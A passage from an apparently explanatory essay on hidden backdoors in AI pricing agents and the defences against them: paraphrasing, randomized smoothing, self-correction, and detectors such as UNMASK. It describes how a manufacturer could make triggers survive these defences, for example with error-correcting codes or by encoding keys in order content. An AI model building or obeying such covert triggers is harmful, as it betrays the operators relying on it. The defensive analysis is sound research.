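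Real emails may not satisfy these conditions. Names, product codes and amounts must stay the same, and a technical term may have no synonym. The walk can't change these parts, so any bits in them remain. The check on meaning will also make mistakes. If it wrongly accepts a change of meaning in 1% of edits, the chance of at least one such mistake in 100 edits is 63%. The retailer can check every version against the original email to prevent small shifts from adding up, but a stricter check also blocks more of the edits the walk needs.

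If an email had only one possible wording, the walk would have no other wording to move to, but the manufacturer also couldn't hide anything in the wording. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about watermarks, using the example of a prompt that asks for the solution to a set of equations in a fixed format. Converting emails to a canonical form deliberately limits each one to a single wording.

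### Fresh randomness

A language model can also run without randomness, by always choosing the most likely next word. The same email then always gives the same paraphrase, which makes the agent easier to test. But a manufacturer with a copy of the paraphraser can then work out in advance what the agent will read.

Suppose the clause needs a 128-bit password, which arrives as 16 bits in each of eight emails. The manufacturer can write many versions of the first email, paraphrase them on its own computers, and send the one whose paraphrase contains the right 16 bits. This takes about 65,536 attempts on average. All eight emails take about half a million attempts, which is feasible for a company. Because the manufacturer selects emails by their paraphrases, it doesn't have to understand how the paraphraser works, and the hidden bits don't have to survive paraphrasing.

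The manufacturer can't make this selection if the paraphraser draws new random numbers after the email arrives. It can only choose an email that leads to a certain range of paraphrases. In the best case, the new wording is independent of the old one and each of the 128 bits is as likely to be 0 as 1, so the chance that eight emails in a row deliver the password is 2^−128. In practice, a paraphrase keeps some of the original wording, so the chance is higher, and the manufacturer can raise it further with an error-correcting code. But it can no longer check that the trigger will work before sending an email.

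The random numbers must be unpredictable, so they can't be derived from the email or the time of day. The manufacturer also mustn't be able to keep requesting paraphrases until it gets one it likes. It can still get more attempts by sending more emails, so the retailer should limit how many it can send and how many the agent remembers. If the retailer stores the paraphrases, it can later check what the agent read, and replay the decision if the shop undercuts it.

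The paraphraser is also a neural network, and it reads the manufacturer's unaltered text. If the manufacturer supplied the paraphraser, it could have hidden a backdoor there too, with a trigger that makes the paraphraser pass on the key. Even a paraphraser without a backdoor might follow an instruction in the email to copy a passage word for word. The retailer should therefore get the paraphraser from someone else and use ordinary software to reject any output that repeats long passages of the original.

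### Bits that the meaning carries

Even a perfect paraphraser, which removes every choice of wording but preserves everything the email means, would let through a password or signature encoded in that meaning. Suppose each email orders between 1 and 100 cases of one of 500 products, in one of eight colours, for delivery on one of five weekdays. There are 100 × 500 × 8 × 5 = 2 million possible orders, so each email can carry 20.9 bits. Seven such emails can carry a 128-bit password, and 25 can carry a 512-bit signature. The paraphraser has to preserve all of these bits because they specify what the customer ordered.

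The manufacturer can do this without a steganographic function by deciding in advance which order stands for which bits and building the network to decode the orders. It may have to pay for the goods it orders, so enquiries that don't commit anyone to buying would be cheaper. Neither an order nor an enquiry would look unusual on its own, and the fresh randomness in the paraphrasing doesn't help because it only affects the wording.

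The content of a trigger can survive paraphrasing even if nobody intended the trigger to have a meaning. One network that Yan and colleagues tested had the trigger phrase "mostly fixer embodiment conscience". ChatGPT treated the words as part of a book review and paraphrased them as a remark about fixing your conscience. This removed the exact phrase but kept its content, which a network that responds to content could still detect.

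This also limits what Zhang and colleagues' theorem can do for the retailer. In their setting, the prompt is fixed before anyone uses the key, and the attacker can move randomly among all good answers to it. Here the manufacturer knows the key when it decides what the email will mean. Random edits that preserve the meaning can remove any signal in the manufacturer's choice of wording, but not in its choice of what to order.

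To remove these bits, the retailer has to lose some of the meaning. A summary leaves out details, but the language model decides which ones, and a summary can still be worded in many ways. The retailer could instead have the model answer fixed questions about each email, such as which of 16 ranges the quantity falls into, which of eight delivery periods the customer wants, and whether the email is a complaint. If ordinary software rejects anything that isn't a permitted answer, the answers carry at most 4 + 3 + 1 = 8 bits per email, however the manufacturer writes it. But the agent then sees only the answers. If a buyer writes that a competitor has offered free delivery on orders above 30 cases, none of the questions covers this, and the agent sets its price without knowing about the offer.

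## Adding random noise to the input

When the input consists of numbers, the retailer can add a little random noise to the market data instead of reducing it to a few permitted answers. It then runs the pricing agent on many noisy copies and uses the average of the resulting prices, a method called smoothing. The retailer hopes that a trigger is delicate enough for the noise to ruin it in nearly every copy, while ordinary market data stays much the same.

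Goldwasser and colleagues analysed smoothing in their 2022 paper as a way to neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. Let h be the supplied network, with outputs between −1 and 1, and let x be an input of d numbers. Draw a vector t of d independent Gaussian random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed network is the average over all such draws:

h̃(x) = E[h(x + t)].

The retailer can only estimate this average. By the paper's bound, the average of k runs is within 0.01 of h̃(x) with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−0.00005k). For 99% certainty, about 106,000 runs are enough, however many numbers the input has. At a million runs a second, this takes about a tenth of a second. If an error of 0.1 is acceptable, about 1,060 runs are enough.

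### The two bounds

Let f* be the correct answer, meaning the best possible prediction for each input. Theorem 7.1 of the paper bounds both the robustness and the accuracy of the smoothed network:

- **Robustness:** |h̃(x) − h̃(y)| ≤ (e√2/σ) × ‖x − y‖ for any inputs x and y, where ‖x − y‖ is the straight-line distance between them.
- **Accuracy:** the average error of h̃ is at most the average error of h plus 2Lσ√d.

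The robustness bound needs no assumptions about the correct answer or the data. It holds for any network whose outputs stay between −1 and 1, including one that a dishonest manufacturer built.

The accuracy bound assumes that moving the input by a distance r changes the correct answer by at most L × r, and that the inputs are spread evenly over some region of finite volume. The proof also sets h and f* to zero outside this region, so strictly speaking the correct answer must fall to zero towards the edge. On average, the noise moves an input by at most σ√d and so changes the correct answer by at most Lσ√d. The factor of 2 allows for noise that moves inputs across the edge.

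A retailer that doesn't trust these assumptions can measure the accuracy instead. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this is safe, because the robustness bound holds whatever the measured accuracy is. The retailer can find the largest σ at which the agent still sets acceptable prices on past market data, then calculate how large a trigger that much noise protects against.

### Why noise limits the change

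The noisy copies of x form a cloud centred on x, and those of y form a cloud of the same shape centred on y. The two smoothed outputs are averages of the same function over these clouds. If the clouds mostly overlap, the averages can't differ much, whatever the function is.

The total variation distance measures the overlap. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two clouds assign to any set of inputs, so it is 0 for identical clouds and 1 for clouds that don't overlap at all. Since h lies between −1 and 1, the averages differ by at most twice this distance. For two Gaussian clouds whose centres are r apart, the distance is 2Φ(r/2σ) − 1, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below z. The standard Gaussian density never exceeds 1/√(2π), so

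|h̃(x) − h̃(y)| ≤ 4Φ(r/2σ) − 2 ≤ √(2/π) × r/σ ≈ 0.80 × r/σ.

The paper's constant, e√2, is about 3.84, nearly five times as large. The middle expression is the best possible bound for networks in general, because a network that outputs 1 on one side of the plane halfway between x and y, and −1 on the other side, reaches it exactly.

The printed proof uses a different argument, which contains a mistake. It bounds ‖u + x − y‖² − ‖u‖² by ‖x − y‖², but this omits the cross term 2⟨u, x − y⟩, which can be arbitrarily large. For example, if u = 1 and x − y = 1, the difference is 3, which exceeds the bound of 1. The theorem's robustness bound is still true because the total variation argument proves a stronger one.

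### A trigger the size of a signature

The paper doesn't apply the theorem to a signature of realistic length, so the numbers below don't appear in it, but they follow directly from its bounds.

Suppose the input has 10,000 bits. Inserting a 512-bit signature and the bit that sets the output changes at most 513 of them, which moves the input by up to √513, or about 22.6. To keep the smoothed output from changing by more than 1/4, the retailer needs a σ of about 348 by the printed constant, or about 72 by the tighter one. Even a change of 1/4 may be too much. If −1 stands for a price of $8 and 1 for $12, a change of 1/4 is 50 cents, enough to undercut the retailer.

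The paper's own example sets L = d^(−3/4), which is 0.001 when d = 10,000. The accuracy bound then allows the error to grow by 0.2 × σ, or about 70 for the larger σ and 14 for the smaller one. Since outputs lie between −1 and 1, the error can never exceed 2, so the bound guarantees nothing about accuracy at this size.

This value of L is already generous. Two inputs of 10,000 bits are at most 100 apart, so the correct answer varies by at most 0.1 over all possible markets. The retailer could replace the agent with a fixed price and be off by no more than 0.05. If the correct answer ranges from −1 to 1, L has to be at least 2/√d, and the allowed error becomes at least 4σ. The bound then means something only if σ is below 0.5, where flipping one bit can still move the smoothed output by almost 1.4. That is true for any number of bits. (The theorem strictly covers inputs spread over a region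 rather than bits, but the paper's example reads it the same way.)

The smoothed agent is nearly useless at these noise levels, although the empty accuracy bound alone doesn't prove it. With σ at 348, the tighter robustness bound limits the difference between the outputs for any two of these inputs to 0.23, even if the inputs differ in every bit. With σ at 72, the limit for inputs that differ in every bit is 1.02, about half the full output range, and it is lower for all other pairs.

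Goldwasser and colleagues mention that similar theorems hold for noise that flips bits, which suits binary inputs better. Such noise doesn't help much here, though. To limit the effect of 513 changed bits to 1/4 for every possible network, the retailer would have to flip each bit with a probability of about 49.65%, which would make each bit almost random.

### Triggers that are small enough

The guarantee works when a trigger moves the input only slightly. Take the key from the rounding example, which takes up seven bits in each of 100 numbers of 32 bits. The table shows how much noise would limit its effect to 1/4 by the tighter bound:

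| Where the key is | Largest change to each number, as a share of its range | σ needed, as a share of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Bits 26 to 32 | 0.000003% | 0.0001% |
| Bits 11 to 17 | 0.1% | 3% |
| Bits 4 to 10 | 12.4% | 400% |

In the first row, the noise is a millionth of each number's range, which is too small for any sensible pricing agent to react to. In the last row, it is four times the range, which is large enough to obscure the market data.

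Rounding every number to its first ten bits would remove the first two keys completely and distort the market less than adding 3% noise does. But smoothing's advantage is that it has no boundaries for a customer to exploit, so changing a loan amount by a dollar barely changes the output anywhere.

The theorem has to cover every network, so it also underestimates how well noise works against a signature, which a single wrong bit invalidates. If the signature covers the whole 10,000-bit input and the noise flips each bit with a probability of 0.1%, the input arrives intact in about one copy in 22,000. The clause then moves the average by less than 0.0001. This noise would disable the backdoor if the manufacturer hadn't expected any, and flipping ten bits in 10,000 would probably do little harm to the agent's prices.

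### A committer that expects the noise

Goldwasser and colleagues concede that a manufacturer who knows how much noise the defender will add can build a trigger that survives it. The manufacturer can plant a backdoor that uses larger changes to the input, or modify the signature construction with an error-correcting code.

For example, suppose the noise flips 5% of the bits. A plain 512-bit signature then survives intact in only four out of a trillion noisy copies. But the manufacturer can write each bit 11 times and build the network to take the majority of each group before checking the signature. The signed message must also survive, so the manufacturer signs only a 32-bit date and repeats its bits the same way. The clause now fires in about 99.7% of the noisy copies, and averaging their outputs gives the retailer almost exactly the price the manufacturer wanted.

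*Authority Backdoor* (2025) uses a backdoor for a benign purpose, locking a network so that a thief who doesn't know the owner's trigger can't use it properly. It smooths the locked network with random noise and looks for a noise level σ at which the owner's trigger still works but triggers reconstructed by a thief fail. The paper reports that more noise makes the lock more robust but can make the network less useful to the owner. The trigger isn't a cryptographic key, but a dishonest manufacturer could train its network to work under noise in the same way.

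Keeping σ secret wouldn't help the retailer much. The manufacturer can design the trigger for the strongest noise at which the agent still sets reasonable prices, since the retailer wouldn't add more than that. Unlike with a randomised paraphraser, the manufacturer can also test the trigger in advance, because averaging over thousands of noisy copies gives nearly the same result every time.

The noise forces the manufacturer to use a bigger trigger. The repeated signature and date take up 5,984 bits of the input instead of 513. A better code would need fewer bits, but no code could reliably deliver the signature and date in fewer than about 760. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that the defender should reasonably be able to detect such large changes by other means, and the retailer can also limit the manufacturer's write access. If the manufacturer controls 672 bits, as in the earlier example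 with stock levels and order volumes, 5% noise leaves room for about 480 reliable bits, too few for a 512-bit signature. A 128-bit password still fits, because repeating it five times takes 640 bits, and it gets through in about 86% of the noisy copies of the input.

### A network that is wrong throughout a neighbourhood

Smoothing was first a defence against ordinary adversarial examples. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter used it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) to certify the answers of classifiers. As Goldwasser and colleagues describe the result, if the classifier is right about most of the points in a small ball around an input, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer to that input and to the points close by. The certified radius is

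R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where p is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer. If 99% of the copies agree and σ is 0.5, no change smaller than about 1.16 can alter the smoothed answer.

The condition is reasonable for an honestly trained classifier, but the retailer can't assume it. In *Oblivious Defense*, Goldwasser and colleagues object that a malicious developer can choose an input in advance and make the network wrong everywhere around it. All the noisy copies then agree on the wrong answer, so p is close to 1 and the certificate looks strong. Eve could do this for the tax filing of a person on her whitelist.

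If an input has 10,000 bits and the noise flips 5% of them, nearly every noisy copy is within 600 flips of the original. The inputs within 600 flips of any one market make up less than one in 2^6,700 of all possible inputs, so the network can be wrong about all of them and ordinary accuracy tests wouldn't reveal it.

Theorem 7.1 doesn't contradict this. Its robustness bound compares the outputs for two nearby inputs, and both can be wrong. Its accuracy bound is an average over all inputs, so one bad neighbourhood has little effect on it. The 2022 paper avoids the assumption about the ball by using bounded numerical outputs instead of classes, but it guarantees consistency between nearby inputs, not correctness at a particular input.

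Still, the objection concerns inputs that the attacker picks before handing over the network. The manufacturer would have to know roughly what some future market will look like, or be able to push the data most of the way there. This is easier for Eve, because she knows the people on her whitelist. If the manufacturer can predict the last week before Christmas well enough, it can make the agent undercut the retailer on all inputs near that prediction, and adding noise won't help. *Oblivious Defense* therefore queries the network at random points that may be far from the given input.

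### What has been tested

Recent work on certified defences mostly starts from a different situation. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) combines input noise with randomised training, and gives joint guarantees against an attacker who tampers with both the training data and the input. One of its training methods adds noise to each training step, and the other trains separate networks on separate parts of the data. Its experiments use CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) covers attackers who change features, labels and test inputs, and criticises earlier certified defences against poisoned data for being limited to simple smoothing methods such as random label flips.

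Both approaches need a defender who controls the training, so the retailer could use them only if it trained a network itself.

There is little evidence on whether adding noise to the input blocks backdoors modelled on the cryptographic ones in finished networks. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, planted such backdoors in two common kinds of image classifier and tried five defences. None removed the backdoor without making the network unusable, but none smoothed the input at the moment of decision. One added noise to the network's weights, and another, SmoothInv, used noisy copies of an image only to reconstruct the trigger. Eggen and colleagues only conjecture that their backdoor is undetectable.

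The random-Fourier-feature backdoor would be a natural test case for smoothing. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues built it with ordinary Python libraries in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026). In a network with 64 inputs and 1,200 hidden units, adding the key flipped 87% of the answers at first, and more than 99% after they tightened one parameter. The network answered correctly on 68.8% of clean inputs, compared with 68.4% for one without the backdoor. They warn that networks this small may not be cryptographically secure. They didn't test smoothing, which they list as future work.

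The construction suggests that smoothing would fail. Adding the key reverses the sign of every hidden unit whatever the input, so it should also reverse the answer for almost every noisy copy. The majority vote over the copies would then flip too, giving h̃(x + key) ≈ −h̃(x).

This doesn't violate the robustness bound, because with enough noise both averages shrink towards zero. In the 64-input network, the key has a length of about 6.3, so the retailer would need a σ of about 20 to keep the difference below 1/4. But if h̃(x) and −h̃(x) differ by less than 1/4, then h̃(x) is within 1/8 of zero, so the clean answer has almost disappeared too. Experiments by Collins and colleagues show that this network's answers quickly become meaningless when the input moves. A random fake key, which has no special relation to the weights, flipped 49% of the answers, about the same share as expected by chance.

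## Correcting the network's answers without finding the trigger

Rounding, paraphrasing and adding noise all change an input before it reaches the network. The retailer could instead reject inputs that carry a key, if it can recognise them. With the plain signature backdoor this may be easy, because the retailer can use the public key in the weights to check each hour's data for a valid signature. But if the manufacturer has hidden the public key by obfuscating the network, a signature looks like any other string of digits.

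### Filters that can't tell a key from ordinary text

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that no efficient filter can protect certain language models from harmful prompts. The filter's owner may query the model while building the filter, but the filter doesn't get the model's weights. The filter must also let through nearly all the prompts from an "innocent" generator, a weak language model that writes many different harmless prompts.

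The attacker writes its prompts with the innocent generator too, but hides a disguised message in the choice of words, as the manufacturer did with the codewords in its emails. The model under attack recovers the message and follows the instructions in it. Which filters fail depends on how the attacker disguises the message:

| Disguise | Cryptographic assumption | Filters that fail |
|---|---|---|
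| A puzzle that takes long to solve | Time-lock puzzles exist | Those that run significantly faster than the model |
| A secret key shared with the model | One-way functions exist | All that run in polynomial time |
| The model's public key, which the filter also has | Public-key encryption exists | All that run in polynomial time |

A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but takes a set amount of computation to solve. Solving the original version requires repeatedly squaring a number modulo a product of two large primes, and nobody knows how to do the steps in parallel.

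None of these results quite fits the retailer, because the retailer has the network's weights. It can run the network before the shop does, so it doesn't have to be slower than the network. It can also read any secret key in the network, unless obfuscation hides it. Ordinary software can enforce a promise never to undercut the retailer by refusing any price below the retailer's, so the retailer doesn't need to recognise keys for that promise.

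A promise to price "reasonably" is harder to enforce this way. Ball and colleagues also prove that some models give harmful answers that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. Their proof defines harm using an oracle that nobody can consult, so it applies to answers whose consequences are hard to foresee.

Editing prompts instead of rejecting them doesn't always help either. If a watermark survives a certain class of edits, Ball and colleagues can construct harmful prompts that survive any efficient filter limited to those edits.

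### A game with a random trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender the network's full description, which is closer to the retailer's position. They define a game about functions that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker picks a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from some known class.
2. Chance draws the trigger x* from that distribution.
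3. The attacker picks a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give the wrong answer on x*, and it may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and has to say which it got.

The attacker must choose f before seeing x*. Otherwise, if each function in the class returned yes for exactly one input, the attacker could choose the f that returns yes for x* and an f* that returns yes for some other random input. Whether the defender received f or f*, it would then see practically the same thing, a function and an input for which that function returns no.

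If the defender has unlimited computing time, the best chance of winning depends on the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination of yes and no. For a class of VC dimension d, this chance is the larger of one half and 1 minus a constant times d × ε.

The defender corrects the suspect function's answers by learning a replacement for it. It takes a random sample of inputs, labels them with the suspect function, and uses them to predict the answer for the input it received. The sample must be small enough to probably miss all the inputs on which f* is wrong. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote of the predictions. If the vote contradicts the suspect function's answer, the defender reports a backdoor. For d = 1,000 and ε of one in a million, each sample has about 200,000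 inputs. With enough votes, the defender's chance of losing is provably at most about 1.5%.

The prediction method in this proof takes exponential time. If the class has an efficient learning algorithm, the defender can use that instead, so Christiano and colleagues conclude that efficiently learnable classes are efficiently defendable. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, the class of all reasonably small circuits is not efficiently defendable.

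The proof lets f be an obfuscated pseudorandom function, which uses a short key to produce answers that look random. To make f*, the attacker "punctures" the key so that it works everywhere except at x* and reveals nothing about the correct answer there. The attacker then writes a wrong answer for x* into the program and obfuscates the result. Even with the whole program and the trigger, the defender can't do noticeably better than guessing the correct answer for x*.

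Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes/no questions about its input and ends at a leaf with the answer. A leaf k questions deep receives one in 2^k of uniformly random inputs. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input therefore reaches a leaf 30 or more questions deep less than once in a million times. A backdoor that affects very few inputs needs a deep leaf, so the defender only has to check how deep the input goes.

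Such a sign is harder to find in other programs. Christiano and colleagues describe a logical formula, found by Thomas Read, with a backdoor on a single input. On random data, every gate in the formula receives each possible combination of signals at least one-eighth of the time. A monitor that looks for unusual combinations at individual gates would therefore not detect the trigger.

The positive results assume a randomly chosen trigger, so they don't protect the retailer from a manufacturer that chooses its own. The negative result still applies, because such a manufacturer can also choose its trigger at random.

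### Triggers that look out of place

Detectors do much better against triggers that don't use cryptography. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents UNMASK, a detector for language models that write an answer by filling in many blanks at once. In one of the paper's backdoored coding models, adding "Please" to a prompt could make the model output a command that deletes sensitive data.

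UNMASK gives each word in the prompt a score, which is the product of two numbers:

- **Influence:** how much the model's first predictions for the answer change when UNMASK blanks out the word. It averages the five positions in the answer that change most.
- **Independence:** m/(m + c), where c is the probability the model gives the word when it sees the rest of the prompt, and m is the probability when the whole prompt is blank.

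Suppose a word has a probability of 0.1% in a blank prompt. If the rest of the prompt raises this to 10%, its independence is about 0.01, but if the rest lowers it to 0.001%, its independence is 0.99. UNMASK flags the prompt if any word's independence exceeds a threshold, which it sets using clean prompts.

Across 40 backdoored models, UNMASK caught 99.3% of the prompts with a trigger and flagged 5% of the clean ones. Wang and colleagues adapted seven older detectors to these models, and the best caught 54.8%. Once UNMASK had found the trigger word, they could also train the model to ignore it, which cut the attack's average success rate from 95% to 1%.

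UNMASK was tested against some attackers that try to avoid detection. It still caught every prompt in tests with the triggers "please", "given" and "function", and in 12 of 16 settings with multi-word triggers. Another attacker trained its backdoor to leave the model's first predictions unchanged, but this reduced the backdoor's success rate from 82% to 6%.

These results don't contradict the impossibility proofs, because UNMASK uses the model's internals and none of the triggers was cryptographic. A key that the manufacturer spreads over a whole email with an error-correcting code should be much harder to catch. Blanking out one word would leave the key readable, so no single word would have much influence, and each word would fit its context because a language model wrote the email.

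### Asking about other inputs

In *Oblivious Defense*, Goldwasser and colleagues work out what the network's answer to an input should be from its answers to other inputs. They never run the network on the input itself, so they don't need to recognize whether it contains a trigger.

They borrow the idea from older work on programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts numbers modulo n, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, pick a random number u and compute

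P(P(x, +, u), +, P(y, −, u)).

If n = 100, x = 37, y = 45 and u = 81, the program first computes 37 + 81 = 18 and 45 − 81 = 64 (both modulo 100), and then 18 + 64 = 82. This is the correct sum of 37 and 45, although the program never adds those two numbers directly.

The probability that all three steps are right is about 0.85³, or 61%. Repeating the calculation with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error less and less likely. With 101 repetitions, the chance that wrong answers form a majority is about 1%.

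This example works only if the errors are random. A dishonest programmer could make P wrong for every sum that starts with 37. That is only one in n of all sums, but P(37, +, u) would be wrong for every u. For the method to be safe against a manufacturer that knows it, each question on its own must look like a completely random input, whatever input the retailer wants answered.

### Two points on a line

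Suppose the correct price is a linear function h of the market data, meaning a constant plus a weighted sum of n numbers. The retailer wants the price for a market x*, which the manufacturer may have chosen. In the simplest version of the trick, the retailer would run the network on a random market u and on x* − u, then add the outputs. But x* − u depends on x*, so the manufacturer can influence where it falls, and it might not be a possible market.

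Goldwasser and colleagues use two random points on a line through x* instead. They scale the inputs to fit in a ball of radius 1 and assume that the possible inputs form a convex set, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Their method then works as follows:

1. Draw a point x uniformly at random from the set.
2. Draw a line from x* through x to the edge of the set, and call its length t.
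3. Pick a second point x′ on this line, at a distance of t × u^(1/n) from x*, where u is a random number between 0 and 1.
4. Run the network on x and x′, and extend the straight line through the two answers back to x*. If x is at distance r and x′ at distance r′, this gives the estimate (r × f(x′) − r′ × f(x))/(r − r′), where f is the network.
5. Discard the estimate if the points are too close together, which means that r/|r − r′| is more than 4n.
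6. Repeat all this many times and take the median of the remaining estimates.

For example, if the network answers $10.90 at distance 0.9 from x* and $10.60 at distance 0.6, the price falls by 10 cents for every 0.1 closer to x*, so it should be $10 at x*.

The formula in step 3 makes x′ uniformly distributed over the whole set, just like x. Picking a uniformly random point on the line wouldn't do this. If x* is the centre of a ball in 1,000 dimensions, half the points picked this way would lie within half a radius of the centre, a region that contains only one part in 2^1,000 of the ball's volume. The manufacturer would then only have to corrupt that region.

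The two points depend on each other because they are on the same line, but each is a random input on its own. So if the network is wrong on at most 1% of inputs, it is unlikely to be wrong on either of them. The proof shows that even after step 5, at most about a third of the estimates can be bad, so the median is good. The corrupted neighbourhood that defeats smoothing has no effect here, because random points almost never fall inside it.

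### What the correction costs

The guarantee holds for every x*, including one the manufacturer has picked. To get within a tolerance δ of the correct price, the network must be accurate to δ/(20n) on at least 99% of inputs, and the correct prices must be equally close to a linear function. With 320 × s pairs of points, the probability that the result is outside the tolerance is then at most 4e^(−s). For s = 20, this takes 12,800 runs of the network and has less than a 1 in 100 million chance of failing. The number of runs doesn't depend on n.

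The main drawback is how accurate the network must be. For a tolerance of 0.1 in 1,000 dimensions, it must be accurate to 0.1/20,000 = 0.000005 on most inputs. If the unit is dollars, the network must be accurate to within 0.0005 cents for the retailer to get a price that is right to within 10 cents. Rounding the network's prices to the nearest cent causes errors of up to half a cent, which would raise the guaranteed tolerance to $100, or to $2 with only 20 dimensions.

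Errors grow this much because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface. In 1,000 dimensions, x and x′ are typically separated by about 0.07% of the line's length, and the method has to extend the line from there back to x*. This magnifies any error in the two answers more than a thousandfold.

The manufacturer can also exploit the tolerance by building tiny systematic errors into the network. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this gives the manufacturer full control over where the result falls within the tolerance. If 10 cents is enough to undercut the retailer, the retailer has to add a safety margin.

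An improved method removes this control on average. It needs a sample of correct answers from an independent source, with only random, symmetric noise. The retailer can compare these with the network's answers to estimate the systematic error, then subtract it. The results then average to the correct price for every x*. When n is large enough, errors grow by a factor of about n^0.9 instead of 20n.

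That may require an enormous n. The proof bounds the chance of failure by 4 × exp(−(ln s)²/1152), where s is the number of correct answers in the sample. This bound guarantees nothing until s reaches about 2 × 10^17, where it falls below 1.

### Curves and yes/no rules

If the correct price is a polynomial of degree d, the retailer can fit a curve through the network's answers at d + 1 random points on the line. Errors can then grow by a factor of 4 × (80nd²)^d. For a quadratic function of 1,000 inputs, the factor is about 4 × 10^11, so the network must be accurate to about 2 × 10^−13 to meet a tolerance of 0.1.

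Goldwasser and colleagues show that a large factor is unavoidable if the retailer wants the true answer and can only query the network. For example, a function that is always 0 and the function 1 − ‖x‖², where ‖x‖ is the distance from the centre of the ball, differ by 1 at the centre. But in 1,000 dimensions, they are less than 0.032 apart on all but about one in seven million inputs, so a network accurate to 0.032 could be approximating either.

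For yes/no rules on n input bits, a defender can replace the whole network instead of correcting its answers one at a time. If each bit is written as +1 or −1, any function of the bits is a weighted sum of parities, where a parity is the product of a chosen set of bits. The method works if each parity's weight in the correct rule is either zero or at least some threshold τ in absolute value.

The retailer first uses the standard Goldreich–Levin algorithm to find the parities with large weights in the suspect network. If the network is accurate enough, a backdoor can't change any weight by more than τ/3, so the list of parities is the same with or without one. The retailer then estimates the weights from independent correct answers and builds a new function from them. Only the list comes from the manufacturer's network, so a backdoor there can't affect the new function.

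Decision trees that ask at most log₂ n questions meet this condition with τ = 2/n. Researchers conjecture that no efficient algorithm can learn all such trees from random examples alone, so having a suspect network helps here. But with 1,024 input bits, the network can be wrong on at most about one input in 38 million. The errors caused by a keyed clause are well below this limit, but ordinary training errors probably exceed it.

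### What counts as a clean answer

Goldwasser and colleagues define security by comparison with a canonical clean model, which is a model, or a distribution of models, that depends only on the task and not on the network the manufacturer supplied. A correction method is secure if its results are essentially the same as the clean model's for every sufficiently accurate network, backdoored or not. The manufacturer's choice among accurate networks then has essentially no effect on the results, much as putting inputs in canonical form removes its choice of wording.

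The definition covers Eve's whitelist, which a canonical form couldn't stop. The tax authority can work out the answer for each person on the whitelist from other, random filings, if the correct decisions follow one of the suitable patterns. The definition doesn't guarantee the right answer for every individual, since the clean model can make mistakes too, but Eve can't choose who benefits from those mistakes.

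The tax authority can check the network's average accuracy on a sample of filings instead of trusting Eve about it, but it generally has to assume that the correct decisions follow a suitable pattern.

Some assumption of this kind is necessary. If the correct answers are independent coin flips, the network's answers to other inputs reveal nothing about x*. Goldwasser and colleagues show that querying the network in this case helps a defender no more than roughly twice as many random examples would. They also use an earlier theorem by Feldman to argue that no method that only queries the network can work for every distribution and still take substantially less work than training a new model. A retailer with enough correct examples can always train a new model and discard the manufacturer's network.

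### Could a pricing agent qualify?

The retailer can run a disclosed network on any market, so it can make the necessary queries. But the proofs for prices require the network to be accurate on uniformly random markets, which real markets are not. Rivals' prices tend to move together, for example, while a random market might combine one rival's highest price with another's lowest. To meet this requirement, the manufacturer would have to train the network on markets that never occur.

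Most pricing rules also have kinks. Suppose the shop promises to charge the retailer's price or its own cost plus $2, whichever is higher. If the retailer charges $10 and cost plus $2 comes to $9, the correct price is $10. But if cost plus $2 is higher in most random markets, most pairs of points will follow that formula, and extending the lines through them to this market will give $9. The correction would then undercut the retailer even if the network had no backdoor. The parties could correct each linear part of the rule separately, but they would have to know what the parts are.

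If the rule really is linear, the manufacturer could just publish its 1,001 weights, and the retailer would have no need for a network.

Simple conditional policies fit better. Tit-for-tat depends on a single bit, so it is one parity with a weight of 1. A policy based on three yes/no questions about a long history has τ = 1/4, and the network may be wrong on up to one in 2,304 random histories.

The source of the independent correct answers is less obvious. In the tax example, an investigation can reveal whether a filing was fraudulent, but the correct price under a promise is whatever the manufacturer promised to charge. The parties could define the promise as the simple rule that the network follows on nearly all inputs. For the three-question policy, every weight is a multiple of 1/4, and errors on one history in 2,304 shift a weight by less than 0.001. The retailer could therefore recover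 the rule exactly by estimating the weights from the network's own answers and rounding each to the nearest multiple of 1/4.

None of these methods covers an agent that reads emails. There is no obvious way to draw a line through an email, and knowing the right answers to random other emails may not help much in finding the right answer to a given one. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open the problem of finding broader patterns that are common in real data and still allow correction. They also suggest using the network's weights, which the retailer has but their methods don't use.

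## Triggers brought about through the environment

An agent that reads emails will often look things up for itself too. It may open web pages, query a public database or follow the news, and a manufacturer that knows its habits can activate a clause without sending it anything. Triggers can reach the pricing agent from its surroundings in four ways:

- The manufacturer leaves a message where the network will read it, such as a product page or an entry in a public ledger.
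- The manufacturer causes some state of the world that the network then observes. It might place orders from certain towns, put an object in front of a camera or, in a game, make a certain series of moves.
- A public event occurs that neither party controls, such as a date or a headline.
- A condition arises from the network's own running, such as a long conversation or a pattern in its past outputs.

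The manufacturer can choose when to send a message or stage a state of the world. If the trigger is a public event or a condition inside the network, the manufacturer has to choose it before handing over the weights, and then wait for it to occur.

### Messages that the network finds for itself

Tool-using agents are language models that can open files, run programs or call other services, so they collect much of their input while they work. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) points out that a backdoor in such an agent can respond to the user's instruction or to the agent's environment, such as a particular file in a directory.

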